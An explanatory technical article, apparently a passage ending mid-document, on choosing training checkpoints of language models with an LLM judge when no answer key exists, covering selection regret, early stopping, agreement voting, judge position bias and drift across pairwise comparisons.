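# Choosing a model checkpoint with an LLM judge when there are no ground-truth labels

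## Checkpoints, validation and the missing labels

Training a language model changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, over hundreds or thousands of steps. Engineers save a copy of the weights at intervals. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that could be used or released. Engineers have to pick one when the run ends, or decide to stop the run early. If the task has an answer key, they can choose mostly by counting correct answers. If it doesn't, a common substitute is a second language model, the judge, which reads and scores the checkpoints' answers.

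The number of candidate checkpoints is usually small. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved the weights every 25 steps and at the end, so their runs of 249, 252 and 756 steps produced 10, 11 and 31 checkpoints. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saved every 100 steps of a 1,000-step run, which produced 10.

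### Where the checkpoints come from

A language model begins as a base model, trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, usually in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data and checkpoints of each stage.

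Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts with finished answers and raises the probability it gives to each word of those answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the other. Olmo 3 did this with a method called direct preference optimization, using about 200,000 pairs. The marking doesn't have to be done by people. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.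 This stage needs prompts, of which Olmo 3 used about 105,000, and a way to compute the reward.

Every stage of training produces its own series of checkpoints, often several in parallel. For supervised fine-tuning of the larger model, Ettinger and colleagues ran four learning rates in parallel (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). They shortlisted checkpoints using a suite of benchmarks, gave each a "vibe test" of informal questions, and then averaged the weights of two checkpoints from different runs. In preference training they also varied the amount of data, because performance on some tasks rose and then fell during training. Their reinforcement learning run had reached 750 steps at the first release. They continued it to 2,300 steps and released that checkpoint too. They stopped there because they had run out of computing power, although scores were still rising.

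Developers run the training stages in different orders. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through preference training before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning first, then preference training and a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

A checkpoint may also serve as the starting point for the next training stage, and the best one to start from can differ from the best one to release. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from fine-tuning checkpoints saved after 1, 8 and 16 epochs (passes through the training data). The runs from the 1-epoch and 16-epoch checkpoints both collapsed. The 16-epoch checkpoint had answered correctly on the first attempt more often than the 8-epoch one, so choosing by accuracy alone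 would have given a bad starting point.

### The procedure when labels exist

The standard way to choose a checkpoint requires dividing the labelled examples into three sets. Developers train the model on the training set, rank its checkpoints on the validation set, and measure the top-ranked checkpoint on the test set.

A checkpoint can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so the validation set used to rank checkpoints has to contain questions that played no part in training. Somebody who scores thirty checkpoints on the same 300 validation questions and keeps the top one will tend to pick a checkpoint that happens to suit those questions, and its validation score will then be too high. A test set of fresh questions, used only after the choice is final, avoids this bias. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to handle very long texts, keeps the checkpoint with the highest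 validation accuracy, takes the earlier one if two tie, and leaves the test set out of the decision. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) likewise evaluates every published checkpoint along the way and applies a held-out suite to the selected one.

Post-hoc selection finishes the run and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. Early stopping ends the run once the score stops improving. Because scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, early stopping usually has a patience setting, so that a single bad score doesn't end the run. With a patience of three, training ends when three epochs in a row have failed to beat the best score so far, and the checkpoint with that best score is kept. If the validation scores are 70, 74, 73, 74 and 72, training stops after the fifth epoch and the second checkpoint is kept, because matching the best score does not count as beating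 it. A third option is to keep the last checkpoint without looking at any scores, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as common practice.

Early stopping saves computing power but relies more heavily on the validation signal. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, point out that the signal then determines which checkpoints will ever exist, as well as how they are ranked. A misleading dip does not harm post-hoc selection if the later scores recover, but under early stopping it can end the run before they do. Their experiments used small classifiers and an image-recognition network rather than language models. No validation signal was best throughout, and a signal that worked well for ranking a finished run could do worse when it also controlled the stopping.

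The two usual signals for comparing language model checkpoints are accuracy, the share of validation questions a checkpoint answers correctly, and validation loss, the average negative log-likelihood it assigns to held-out reference answers. A checkpoint with lower loss can still generate worse answers. Both measures require correct answers prepared in advance.

### Tasks without an answer key

The reward rules that Ettinger and colleagues wrote for reinforcement learning show fairly precisely which kinds of answers a program can check. For mathematics, a program compares the model's result with the known one and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. For instructions such as a word limit, small functions check whether the answer complies. No such program exists for general conversation, so they used a judge that gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. For some prompts the judge was also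 given a reference answer, but for open-ended ones it was given only the prompt and the answer.

Even a reference answer would not be enough to judge the open-ended cases. Two good summaries of one article may share few phrases, good advice depends on who is asking, and the quality of a conversational reply depends partly on what the other person wanted next. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that such measures are consistent and scale easily but do poorly on tasks like story writing, because overlap in wording misses most of what makes a text good.

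"No labels" can mean three different things. Sometimes labels are only expensive, in that competent people could rate the answers and would largely agree, but nobody has paid them to. Open-ended tasks are especially expensive to label because the ratings can't be reused. The answer key to a mathematics test works for every checkpoint of every future run, but a rating of a summary applies only to that summary, and each checkpoint writes new ones. If 31 checkpoints each answer 300 prompts, there are 9,300 texts to rate, and the next run produces 9,300 more. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) describes LLM judges as having emerged to relieve this burden.

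In other cases, people would give different labels. For example, one reader may want a short summary while another wants it to include every figure. Hiring more raters gives a better estimate of how many people hold each preference, but a 60–40 split still doesn't make either one correct. A judge that always returns a single verdict hides this disagreement, and whoever uses it has in effect decided whose preference counts.

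For some outputs, nobody can give a reliable label, at least not in time. It may take years to learn whether career advice was sound, and a long technical argument may be too difficult for anyone available to check. People can still say which answer they prefer, but they are reporting an impression, which may depend on how confident or polished the answer sounds.

How far a developer can check a judge depends on why the labels are missing. If labels are just expensive, the developer can buy a few hundred and see whether the judge agrees with them. If people disagree about the labels, this check works only after the developer has specified which people the judge should match. If nobody can label the outputs reliably, the developer can't buy labels to check against, and even a judge that agrees perfectly with human raters may share their mistakes.

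### What a judge does

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the judge receives an input x (the material under evaluation) combined with a context C (usually a written template containing the criteria) and generates an evaluation. The model produces this evaluation as text in response to a prompt, which is one reason small changes to the prompt can alter the verdict.

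A judge can give its verdict in one of three formats. It can score one answer at a time, for instance by rating a summary from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. Scales of 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 are also common. It can compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Some versions of this format allow ties, and some separate a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. Or it can rank several answers from best to worst. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) calls the first two formats pointwise grading and pairwise selection.

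Scores, comparisons and rankings can each be reduced to one number per checkpoint. For scores, this is the average over the prompts. For comparisons, it is usually the win rate against a fixed opponent, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the checkpoint's answer, counting a tie as half a win. For rankings, it can be the average position.

### Quality, judge score and regret

Suppose a run has left checkpoints numbered 1 to T. Checkpoint t has a true quality, Q(t), which nobody knows. The judge reports a score, J(t). The rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest J, which we can write as

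t̂ = arg max J(t).

The cost of a mistake is the selection regret, the quality of the best available checkpoint minus the quality of the one chosen:

regret = max Q(t) − Q(t̂).

Regret is zero if the judge picks the best checkpoint and positive if it picks a worse one. Apicella and colleagues measure nearly the same thing, but divide by the best checkpoint's performance to get a relative loss. They can compute it because they have labels for the test set.

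If the standard is human preference, "ground truth" is a fact about a group of people. One workable definition of Q(t) is the probability that a person drawn at random from a stated population prefers checkpoint t's answer to a fixed reference model's answer on a prompt drawn at random from a stated collection, again counting ties as half. Each actual rating is then one draw from that population and may be untypical. The preferred answer doesn't have to be true. Changing the population, the collection of prompts, or the question put to raters ("which is more accurate?" instead of "which do you prefer?") changes Q and possibly which checkpoint is best.

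Here is an invented run with four checkpoints, with quality and judge scores both expressed as win rates in per cent.

| Checkpoint | True quality Q | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 55 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 62 | 68 |
| 3 | 63 | 61 | 71 |
| 4 | 58 | 66 | 66 |

The best checkpoint is number 3. Judge A gives its highest score to number 4, so its regret is 63 − 58 = 5 points. Judge B's scores are clearly less accurate, since it overrates every checkpoint by 8 points while judge A is off by less than 4 points on average. But judge B picks number 3 and has zero regret, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

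More generally, write e(t) for the judge's error, J(t) − Q(t). A worse checkpoint a overtakes a better checkpoint b when

e(a) − e(b) > Q(b) − Q(a),

that is, when the difference between the two errors is larger than the difference in quality. Judge A overrated number 4 by 8 points and underrated number 3 by 2, a difference of 10, which was more than enough to cover a true gap of 5. Had the true gap been 12, the same errors would have done no harm. Checkpoints that are close in quality are easy to put in the wrong order, but then a mistake between them costs little.

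Early stopping changes the outcome again. With a patience of one, the run ends after checkpoint 3, because judge A gives it 61 and checkpoint 2 scored 62, so the rule keeps checkpoint 2. The regret is 3 points, which is less than under post-hoc selection, but only because the run ended before the judge could overrate checkpoint 4. In a real run without labels, the developer doesn't have the Q column and can't tell directly whether stopping early helped or hurt.

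## How much the choice of checkpoint matters

When a task has an answer key, researchers can measure the quality of every checkpoint and see how much the choice matters. Chang and colleagues did this for 1,038 checkpoints from 75 supervised fine-tuning runs, which trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems or answer commonsense questions. A program compared each answer with the correct one. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

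Keeping the last checkpoint avoids most of that loss. The best checkpoint beat the last by 0.97 points on average, and this is an overestimate because the researchers picked and scored the best checkpoint on the same questions. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32). The deficit was still 0.57 points when the researchers considered only every fourth checkpoint and the last.

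In these runs, even the best selection rule could have gained less than a point over the simplest default, and one plausible-looking rule lost nearly as much.

### More data, validation loss and the last checkpoint

A new selection rule can beat a bad rule and still not be worth using. Chang and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the rule chooses better with more validation data, whether it beats validation loss, and whether it beats keeping the last checkpoint.

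The researchers also examined these questions for two rules besides validation loss. Accuracy selection keeps the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. Checkpoint agreement, explained below, only compares the checkpoints' answers with one another, so it needs no answer key. For 60 of the mathematics runs, the researchers applied each rule with 32 validation examples, then with more, up to the full set of just over 300. They scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions. Later they fixed the whole procedure in advance, trained 12 new runs on commonsense questions, and compared selection using 32 validation questions with selection using 1,024.

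The table gives the differences in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns use the full validation set.

| Tasks and rule | Full validation set instead of 32 examples | Against validation loss | Against the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
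| Mathematics, validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Commonsense, accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense, validation loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Selecting by accuracy and selecting by agreement both improved with more data, and both clearly beat selecting by validation loss. Neither clearly beat using the last checkpoint. Every interval for that comparison includes zero, so the data don't settle whether the choice makes a difference. For accuracy selection in mathematics, they are compatible with a gain or a loss of about a third of a point.

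Results also varied considerably across the mathematics runs. Accuracy selection did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 combinations of model, task and training set-up, and worse in 10. With only 32 validation examples, its average was 0.31 points below the last checkpoint, although the interval (−0.71 to 0.06) again just includes zero. A further test on 12 of the existing runs used 1,024 distinct school mathematics questions for validation. More data again improved accuracy selection, by 0.40 points, but the interval for its lead over the last checkpoint was −0.36 to 1.34.

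In these results, keeping the last checkpoint was better than selecting by validation loss, and it costs nothing. Beating validation loss is therefore a weak recommendation for a selection rule. An LLM judge also has to pick a better checkpoint than the last one, or the developer has paid for thousands of judge calls and gained nothing.

### Why validation loss goes wrong

In the mathematics runs, more data hardly improved checkpoint selection by validation loss, which suggests that random error was not the main problem. Loss also depends on how confident a checkpoint is, so it can get worse while accuracy improves.

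Suppose ten validation questions each have two options. An early checkpoint gives the right option a probability of 0.7 on seven questions and 0.4 on the other three, so it gets seven right with an average loss of 0.52. A later, more confident checkpoint gives the right option 0.99 on eight questions and 0.01 on two. It gets eight right, but its average loss rises to 0.93 because the two confident mistakes outweigh the extra correct answer. For long answers, the loss is an average over every word of a reference solution, so it also penalises a checkpoint that reaches the right result in different words.

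*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes this pattern in real training runs. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems stayed stable over many epochs while perplexity, the exponential of the loss, kept rising. The rising loss was a misleading guide to accuracy on these problems, although models in this state did tend to be less robust and to generalise less well.

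Validation loss does better when the candidates differ in their training settings. For *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained 224 models on four commercial tasks, varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step). They had a language model grade the outputs on 200 test prompts per task. Among models with the same starting point, data and training method, those with lower loss tended to be judged better. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss gave the same order as ranking them from best to worst judged quality.

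The relation did not hold when they varied the number of epochs. Loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, while the judged score held steady or improved up to eight epochs. This comparison is closer to choosing a checkpoint, because checkpoints from one run also differ mainly in how long they have trained, but here each number of epochs was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. The judge also wasn't neutral. The company had revised the training examples until they passed the same kind of evaluation, so a model that imitated them more closely could be expected to score well.

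A different measure would also have led to a different choice. O'Neill and colleagues used a benchmark that a program can check to test how well the models still followed general instructions, such as a required format. This ability declined with more epochs in about half of the cases. In one of them, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight, although the judged task score alone gave no reason to prefer the shorter run.

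### Loss as a stopping signal

The case against validation loss is weaker if the signal used to choose a checkpoint is also used to stop training. Apicella and colleagues compared selection with and without early stopping on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. They measured each choice by its relative shortfall from the best checkpoint in the full run. They reported the 95th percentile of these shortfalls, which shows how large the shortfall was in bad cases.

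One result from the tabular data shows the reversal. The models were trained on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, and the target was macro-F1, which measures classification quality with every class weighted equally. After a full run, the 95th-percentile shortfall was 17% when choosing by validation macro-F1 and 31% when choosing by loss. With early stopping and a patience of 20 epochs, the shortfall rose to 43% for macro-F1 and 34% for loss. Macro-F1 was therefore better for ranking the checkpoints of a full run but riskier for deciding when to stop.

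A likely reason is that a metric such as accuracy changes only when a prediction flips from wrong to right or back. It can stay flat for many epochs while the model is still improving, and the paper's stopping rule counts a tie as no improvement. Loss also reflects small changes in probability, so stopping on loss may let training run longer. On the image datasets, however, the best stopping signal depended on which loss the network had trained on, and in some cases it was the target metric. The percentages shouldn't be carried over to language models, but they give a reason to test a stopping signal separately.

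### Checkpoint agreement

The label-free rule in the table works by letting the checkpoints vote. Every checkpoint answers the same n prompts. For each prompt x, the rule finds the most common answer, which we can call a\*(x). A checkpoint's score is the share of prompts on which its own answer, aₜ(x), is the most common one:

A(t) = (1/n) Σ 1[aₜ(x) = a\*(x)].

The sum runs over the prompts, and the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The checkpoint with the highest score is kept. Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and three prompts whose answers are numbers.

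| Prompt | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 42 | 30 | 42 | 40 | 42 |
| Agreement score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | |

Checkpoint 3 wins, and choosing it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Voting is a reasonable method here because a mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If the checkpoints make different mistakes, their votes are split among the wrong answers and the right one gets the most.

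The rule fails if the checkpoints share a mistake. Suppose the correct answers are 12, 8 and 40. Then checkpoint 4 got all three right but has the lowest score, because it had learned something the other checkpoints hadn't. Shared mistakes are plausible here because all the checkpoints started from the same model and trained on the same data. A checkpoint that improves suddenly near the end of a run will also disagree with most of the earlier ones.

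Checkpoint agreement still did well in the experiments. Measured against validation loss, its average results were slightly better than those of accuracy selection, which used the correct answers. In the 48 runs tested on school mathematics, it beat the last checkpoint by 0.25 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.47. Chang and colleagues treat that subgroup as descriptive, and the method had no such lead on the harder mathematics problems or the commonsense questions.

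Agreement needs answers that are short enough to compare exactly. Two good summaries of an article will almost never be identical, so almost every prompt would end in a tie, with one vote for each summary. Chang and colleagues break ties by the order in which the checkpoints are stored, so their rule would pick the first checkpoint on almost every prompt, whatever it had written. Somebody could count summaries with the same meaning as equal, but a person or another model would have to decide whether the meanings match, so open-ended tasks would still need a judge.

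### Using the logs of reinforcement learning

Checkpoints from reinforcement learning can also be ranked without a separate validation set. The model already answers questions and receives rewards during training, and Nguyen and colleagues use these records to rank the checkpoints. They look at the questions on which the model was least confident, on the theory that success on hard questions indicates general ability better than a high average does.

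Their method, uncertainty-guided checkpoint selection, starts with the training steps just before a checkpoint, 100 of them in the main experiments. The model gave eight answers to each question in this window. For every answer the method computes the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word),

u = −(1/L) Σ log p(token i | question, earlier tokens),

where L is the answer's length in tokens. A high value means that the model was unsure of what it was writing. The method averages u over the eight answers, sorts the questions by this average and keeps the most uncertain few per cent. The checkpoint's score is the mean reward on those questions. With eight questions per step, a window holds 800 questions, so a cut-off of 3% leaves 24 of them. All the numbers are already in the training log, and the extra computation is negligible.

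Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three small models, each with at most about a billion parameters, and three mathematics training sets. They scored the selected checkpoints on four benchmarks, giving 12 comparisons per training set. Their method had the best score, or tied for it, in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12, while keeping the last checkpoint did so in 2, 2 and 3. The last checkpoint looks like a weaker default here than in supervised fine-tuning, which fits their observation that reinforcement learning is unstable and neighbouring checkpoints can differ a lot.

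But the evidence is limited. Each setting had three runs, and one benchmark had only 50 problems, so a lead of 2.5 to 5 points on it is two or three problems at most. The researchers also chose the percentage cut-off using results on one of the four benchmarks, which gives their method some advantage there.

The method needs no validation set, but it still needs a trustworthy reward for every training answer. In these experiments, the rewards depended on known answers to the questions. If a judge supplied the rewards instead, a checkpoint's score would be the judge's ratings of the answers the model was least confident in, and any errors in those ratings would directly affect the ranking. The method also can't be used for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy finished answers and there are no rewards to log.

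### How far the figures carry

Keeping the last checkpoint is a sensible default only if the training run ended well. Chang and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily during training, so the weights changed less and less towards the end. O'Neill and colleagues tried one model with a learning rate that was too high and never decreased. Its validation loss finished 1.7 to 5.0 above its value at the best checkpoint. A rise of 1.7 means the typical probability of a reference token fell by a factor of more than five. A validation signal doesn't need to be very accurate to detect a failure that large.

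When a run does end well, the late checkpoints can be too similar for an average score to separate them. Shi and Chen (2026), in *Paritok-4B*, trained a model to shorten the files and messages that a coding agent sends to a larger model. They compared the last five checkpoints on 100 passages instead of using loss to decide when to stop. One measure was how often a checkpoint agreed with the model that produced its training examples on whether to delete a passage entirely. The five were within 3 points of one another, while the 95% interval for the one they released ran from 39% to 59%. Step 2,200 was marginally best overall, but they released step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. Four tests are few, but they could reveal specific faults that the averages missed.

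For tasks like those of Chang and colleagues, the best checkpoint's 0.97-point lead over the last one limits how much a judge could add on average. A judge could conceivably still choose better than selection by accuracy, because it needs no answer key and a developer can therefore give it many more prompts. More validation data did improve the choice. But extra prompts mainly reduce random error, and the results for validation loss suggest that they do little about systematic error.

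These experiments don't show how much could be gained by choosing among checkpoints for summaries, advice or conversation. The best checkpoint may be indistinguishable from the last, or it may be much better, for instance if later training improves the content of the answers but makes them longer than readers want. The mathematics and commonsense results also don't measure how well a judge chooses, because a program marked the answers. O'Neill and colleagues used a judge, but as the standard of quality, so their correlations don't show whether people would have ranked the models in the same order.

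## How a judge picks a checkpoint or stops a run

A developer can use a judge to rank the checkpoints of a finished run or to decide when to stop a run in progress. The procedure is nearly the same in both cases. The developer fixes a set of prompts, has every checkpoint answer them, asks the judge for verdicts on the answers, turns the verdicts into one number per checkpoint and applies a rule to those numbers. The developer's choices in these steps can change which checkpoint is selected.

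### From prompts to a decision

Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts, because otherwise one could score higher just by getting easier ones. The prompts also need to be new to the model. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) divides a public collection into 34,994 prompts for training, 512 for validation and 2,000 for final testing, and scores its checkpoints on 128 of the validation prompts. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, generates a fresh batch of questions for selection and discards any that also occur in the training data.

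The developer then chooses the decoding settings, which control how a model turns its probabilities into text. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next token, so its answers are nearly repeatable. At higher temperatures, it picks tokens partly at random. *PragReST* generates one answer per question at temperature 0. *What should post-training optimize?* samples 32 answers per prompt and averages the scores of the best ten, because it studies models whose users will generate many answers and keep the best. Its scores come from a reward model, which is trained to output a quality score, rather than from a prompted judge. The settings should resemble the intended use and stay the same for every checkpoint, including the length limit, since a checkpoint whose answers get cut off will look worse than it is.

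When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the answer shown first won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 questions, which is more than chance would explain. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17, which could be chance.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. If the judge prefers the same answer both times, that answer wins; otherwise the prompt counts as a tie. Without the swap, a judge that always picked the first answer would give the newer checkpoint a 100% win rate if its answers always came first. With the swap, every prompt would be a tie and the win rate would be 50%, which is useless but favours neither checkpoint.

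Ties under this rule can be common. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied it with GPT-4 on 256 prompts. One version of their model beat its predecessor on 55.5% of the prompts, lost on 11.7% and tied on 32.8%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 71.9%.

An alternative that needs fewer judge calls is to show each pair once, in random order. The order then adds random error but on average favours neither side. Swapping and shuffling don't correct other biases, such as a preference for long answers.

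The last step is to apply the selection or stopping rule. The developer should settle this rule before seeing any test results, as in *InfoMem*.

Judging checkpoints takes money and time. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* reports that judging one model on AlpacaEval costs about $24. This benchmark has 805 instructions, and a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. At that price, judging ten checkpoints from a run would cost about $240. Nguyen and colleagues point out that generating answers for every checkpoint can also lengthen training considerably.

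### Choosing the opponent

In pairwise judging, each checkpoint's opponent can be a fixed reference model, the previous checkpoint, or each of the other checkpoints. With ten checkpoints and 250 prompts, and with each pair of responses judged in both orders, these options require 5,000, 4,500 and 22,500 judge calls respectively.

Comparing every checkpoint with the same reference model puts them all on one scale. *CARE* (2026) did this to track a reinforcement learning run, using a reference model that had played no part in the training. The win rate against it rose from 16% before training to 30%, 52% and 69% after 100, 200 and 300 steps. Scores on a separate instruction-following benchmark also rose, from 74.8 to 84.0.

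The reference that checkpoints are compared against shouldn't be much stronger or weaker than they are. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 models using each one as the reference, then compared these rankings with one based on all possible pairs. Mid-ranked references produced the closest match, and the strongest model, o3, produced the worst. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. Changing the reference affected the results about as much as changing the judge. During a training run, the checkpoints may also improve so much that a reference that was evenly matched at the start is too weak by the end.

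To decide when to stop a run, a developer can have the judge compare each checkpoint with the previous one to see whether the latest training helped. These comparisons may be unreliable because neighbouring checkpoints are often very similar. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that a judge's inconsistencies are concentrated in pairs of similar quality. They argue that these errors do little harm when ranking many texts or systems, because pairs that differ widely in quality largely determine the order. A chain of neighbouring checkpoints may contain no such pairs, so this argument may not apply to early stopping.

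Small errors can therefore accumulate. Suppose each checkpoint is slightly worse than the one before and deserves to win 49% of the comparisons. With 250 prompts, that is practically indistinguishable from 50%. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into ratings, gives each checkpoint a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

Under this model, ten such steps leave the last checkpoint with a 40% chance of beating the first, but the chain never compares the two. If the judge also gives each newer checkpoint a 2-point advantage, say because its answers are a little longer, the expected win rate is 51% at every step. The run then appears to improve ten times in a row while getting steadily worse. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed opponent would make a slow decline easier to see, though the judge would still favor longer answers,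 and that bias could hide the decline.

The verdicts can also form a cycle. In this invented example, a run saves checkpoints A, B and C in that order, and the judge's preferences depend on the type of prompt.

| Prompts | Judge's order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First third | C, B, A |
| Second third | B, A, C |
| Last third | A, C, B |

B beats A on two-thirds of the prompts, and C beats B on two-thirds. If further training produced a fourth checkpoint that wrote the same answers as A, it would beat C on two-thirds as well. Each new checkpoint would then have beaten the one before it, even though the fourth writes the same answers as the first and the judge didn't contradict itself on any prompt.

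LLM judges sometimes have non-transitive preferences, such as preferring model A's answer to B's and B's to C's, but not A's to C's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with sets of three models. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, it happened on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% whether or not the models were similar. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced the rate by 17 to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo. It didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose verdicts depended on order for more than 96% of prompts.

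However, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models, averaged over all prompts, contained no circles when it saw each pair of answers in both orders, and very few when it saw each pair in one random order. Circles are probably uncommon with a good judge. Drift is the more likely danger, because small errors can cause it without any contradictions.

Comparing every pair of checkpoints can reveal both problems. The developer fits Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results and keeps the strongest checkpoint. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that only 20% of their models kept the same rank with each of the 20 possible fixed opponents, so there is some value in not having to choose one. Ranking by all pairs also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, but only from 0.950 to 0.964.

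With few candidates, comparing every pair is practical. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a fixed opponent for three models or fewer. For a longer run, a sensible compromise is to narrow the field with a fixed opponent, then compare the few checkpoints that remain directly with each other.

### Scores, pairs and lists

Scoring one answer at a time takes one call per answer and avoids order effects and the need to choose an opponent. But good checkpoints tend to get nearly the same score. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall.

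The same judges still named winners when they had to compare the answers. On average, 13.6% of repeated trials went against the majority verdict for the same pair. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced these disagreements but didn't eliminate them. Forcing a choice can reveal a real difference that a coarse scale misses, but it can also make a trivial difference look decisive.

A judge can also combine scoring with comparison. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* tests several formats, including ones where the judge names the better answer, grades how much better it is, or sees both answers and scores each from 0 to 10. Different formats can give different rankings. *RankJudge* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between results from separate scores and from direct comparisons, although it ranked judges rather than the models they judge.

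*Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) describes a selection procedure based on listwise ranking, where the judge orders several answers at once. The checkpoints came from fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images, many of which contained text.

The judge first scores each checkpoint's answers separately to eliminate the clearly bad checkpoints. For each question, it then ranks the answers from four to six of the remaining checkpoints. Each rank earns points, such as four for first place and zero for last among five checkpoints, and each checkpoint's points are averaged over the questions. Pairwise comparisons settle close cases among the leaders, and people check a small number that are still uncertain.

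Xu, Li and Salas tested each format's stability by repeating the selection on random subsets of 500 to 800 examples from a pool of about 2,400. Their measure of how consistently the same checkpoint came first was 0.38 for separate scores, 0.82 for listwise ranking and 0.89 for the final pairwise stage. The gaps between checkpoints also widened. The step-2,000 checkpoint beat the step-12,000 checkpoint on 57% of examples with separate scores and on 69% with listwise ranking.

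These differences are large, but they measure stability, and even a judge that always preferred the longest answer would be extremely consistent. The pairwise stage also had fewer candidates to choose from, so its 0.89 isn't directly comparable with the other figures. The paper claims that the complete procedure agrees best with human judgement but gives no figures for that agreement.

The choice of examples made a large difference too. Some images had text so blurred that even people couldn't tell whether an answer was right. After the researchers removed these images, the share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between subsets fell from 32.5% to 11.2%. A developer might gain more by discarding prompts that nobody can judge than by changing the format.

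Listwise ranking makes order effects harder to remove. A developer can run a pair of answers in both orders, but five answers have 120 possible orders, so the developer has to shuffle them and hope the effects average out.

An older approach leaves the final decision to people. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) grouped checkpoints by how far they had moved from the starting model and used a reward model to shortlist one or two per group. The researchers then read 10 to 20 outputs and picked the best checkpoint.

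### Stopping on 253 prompts

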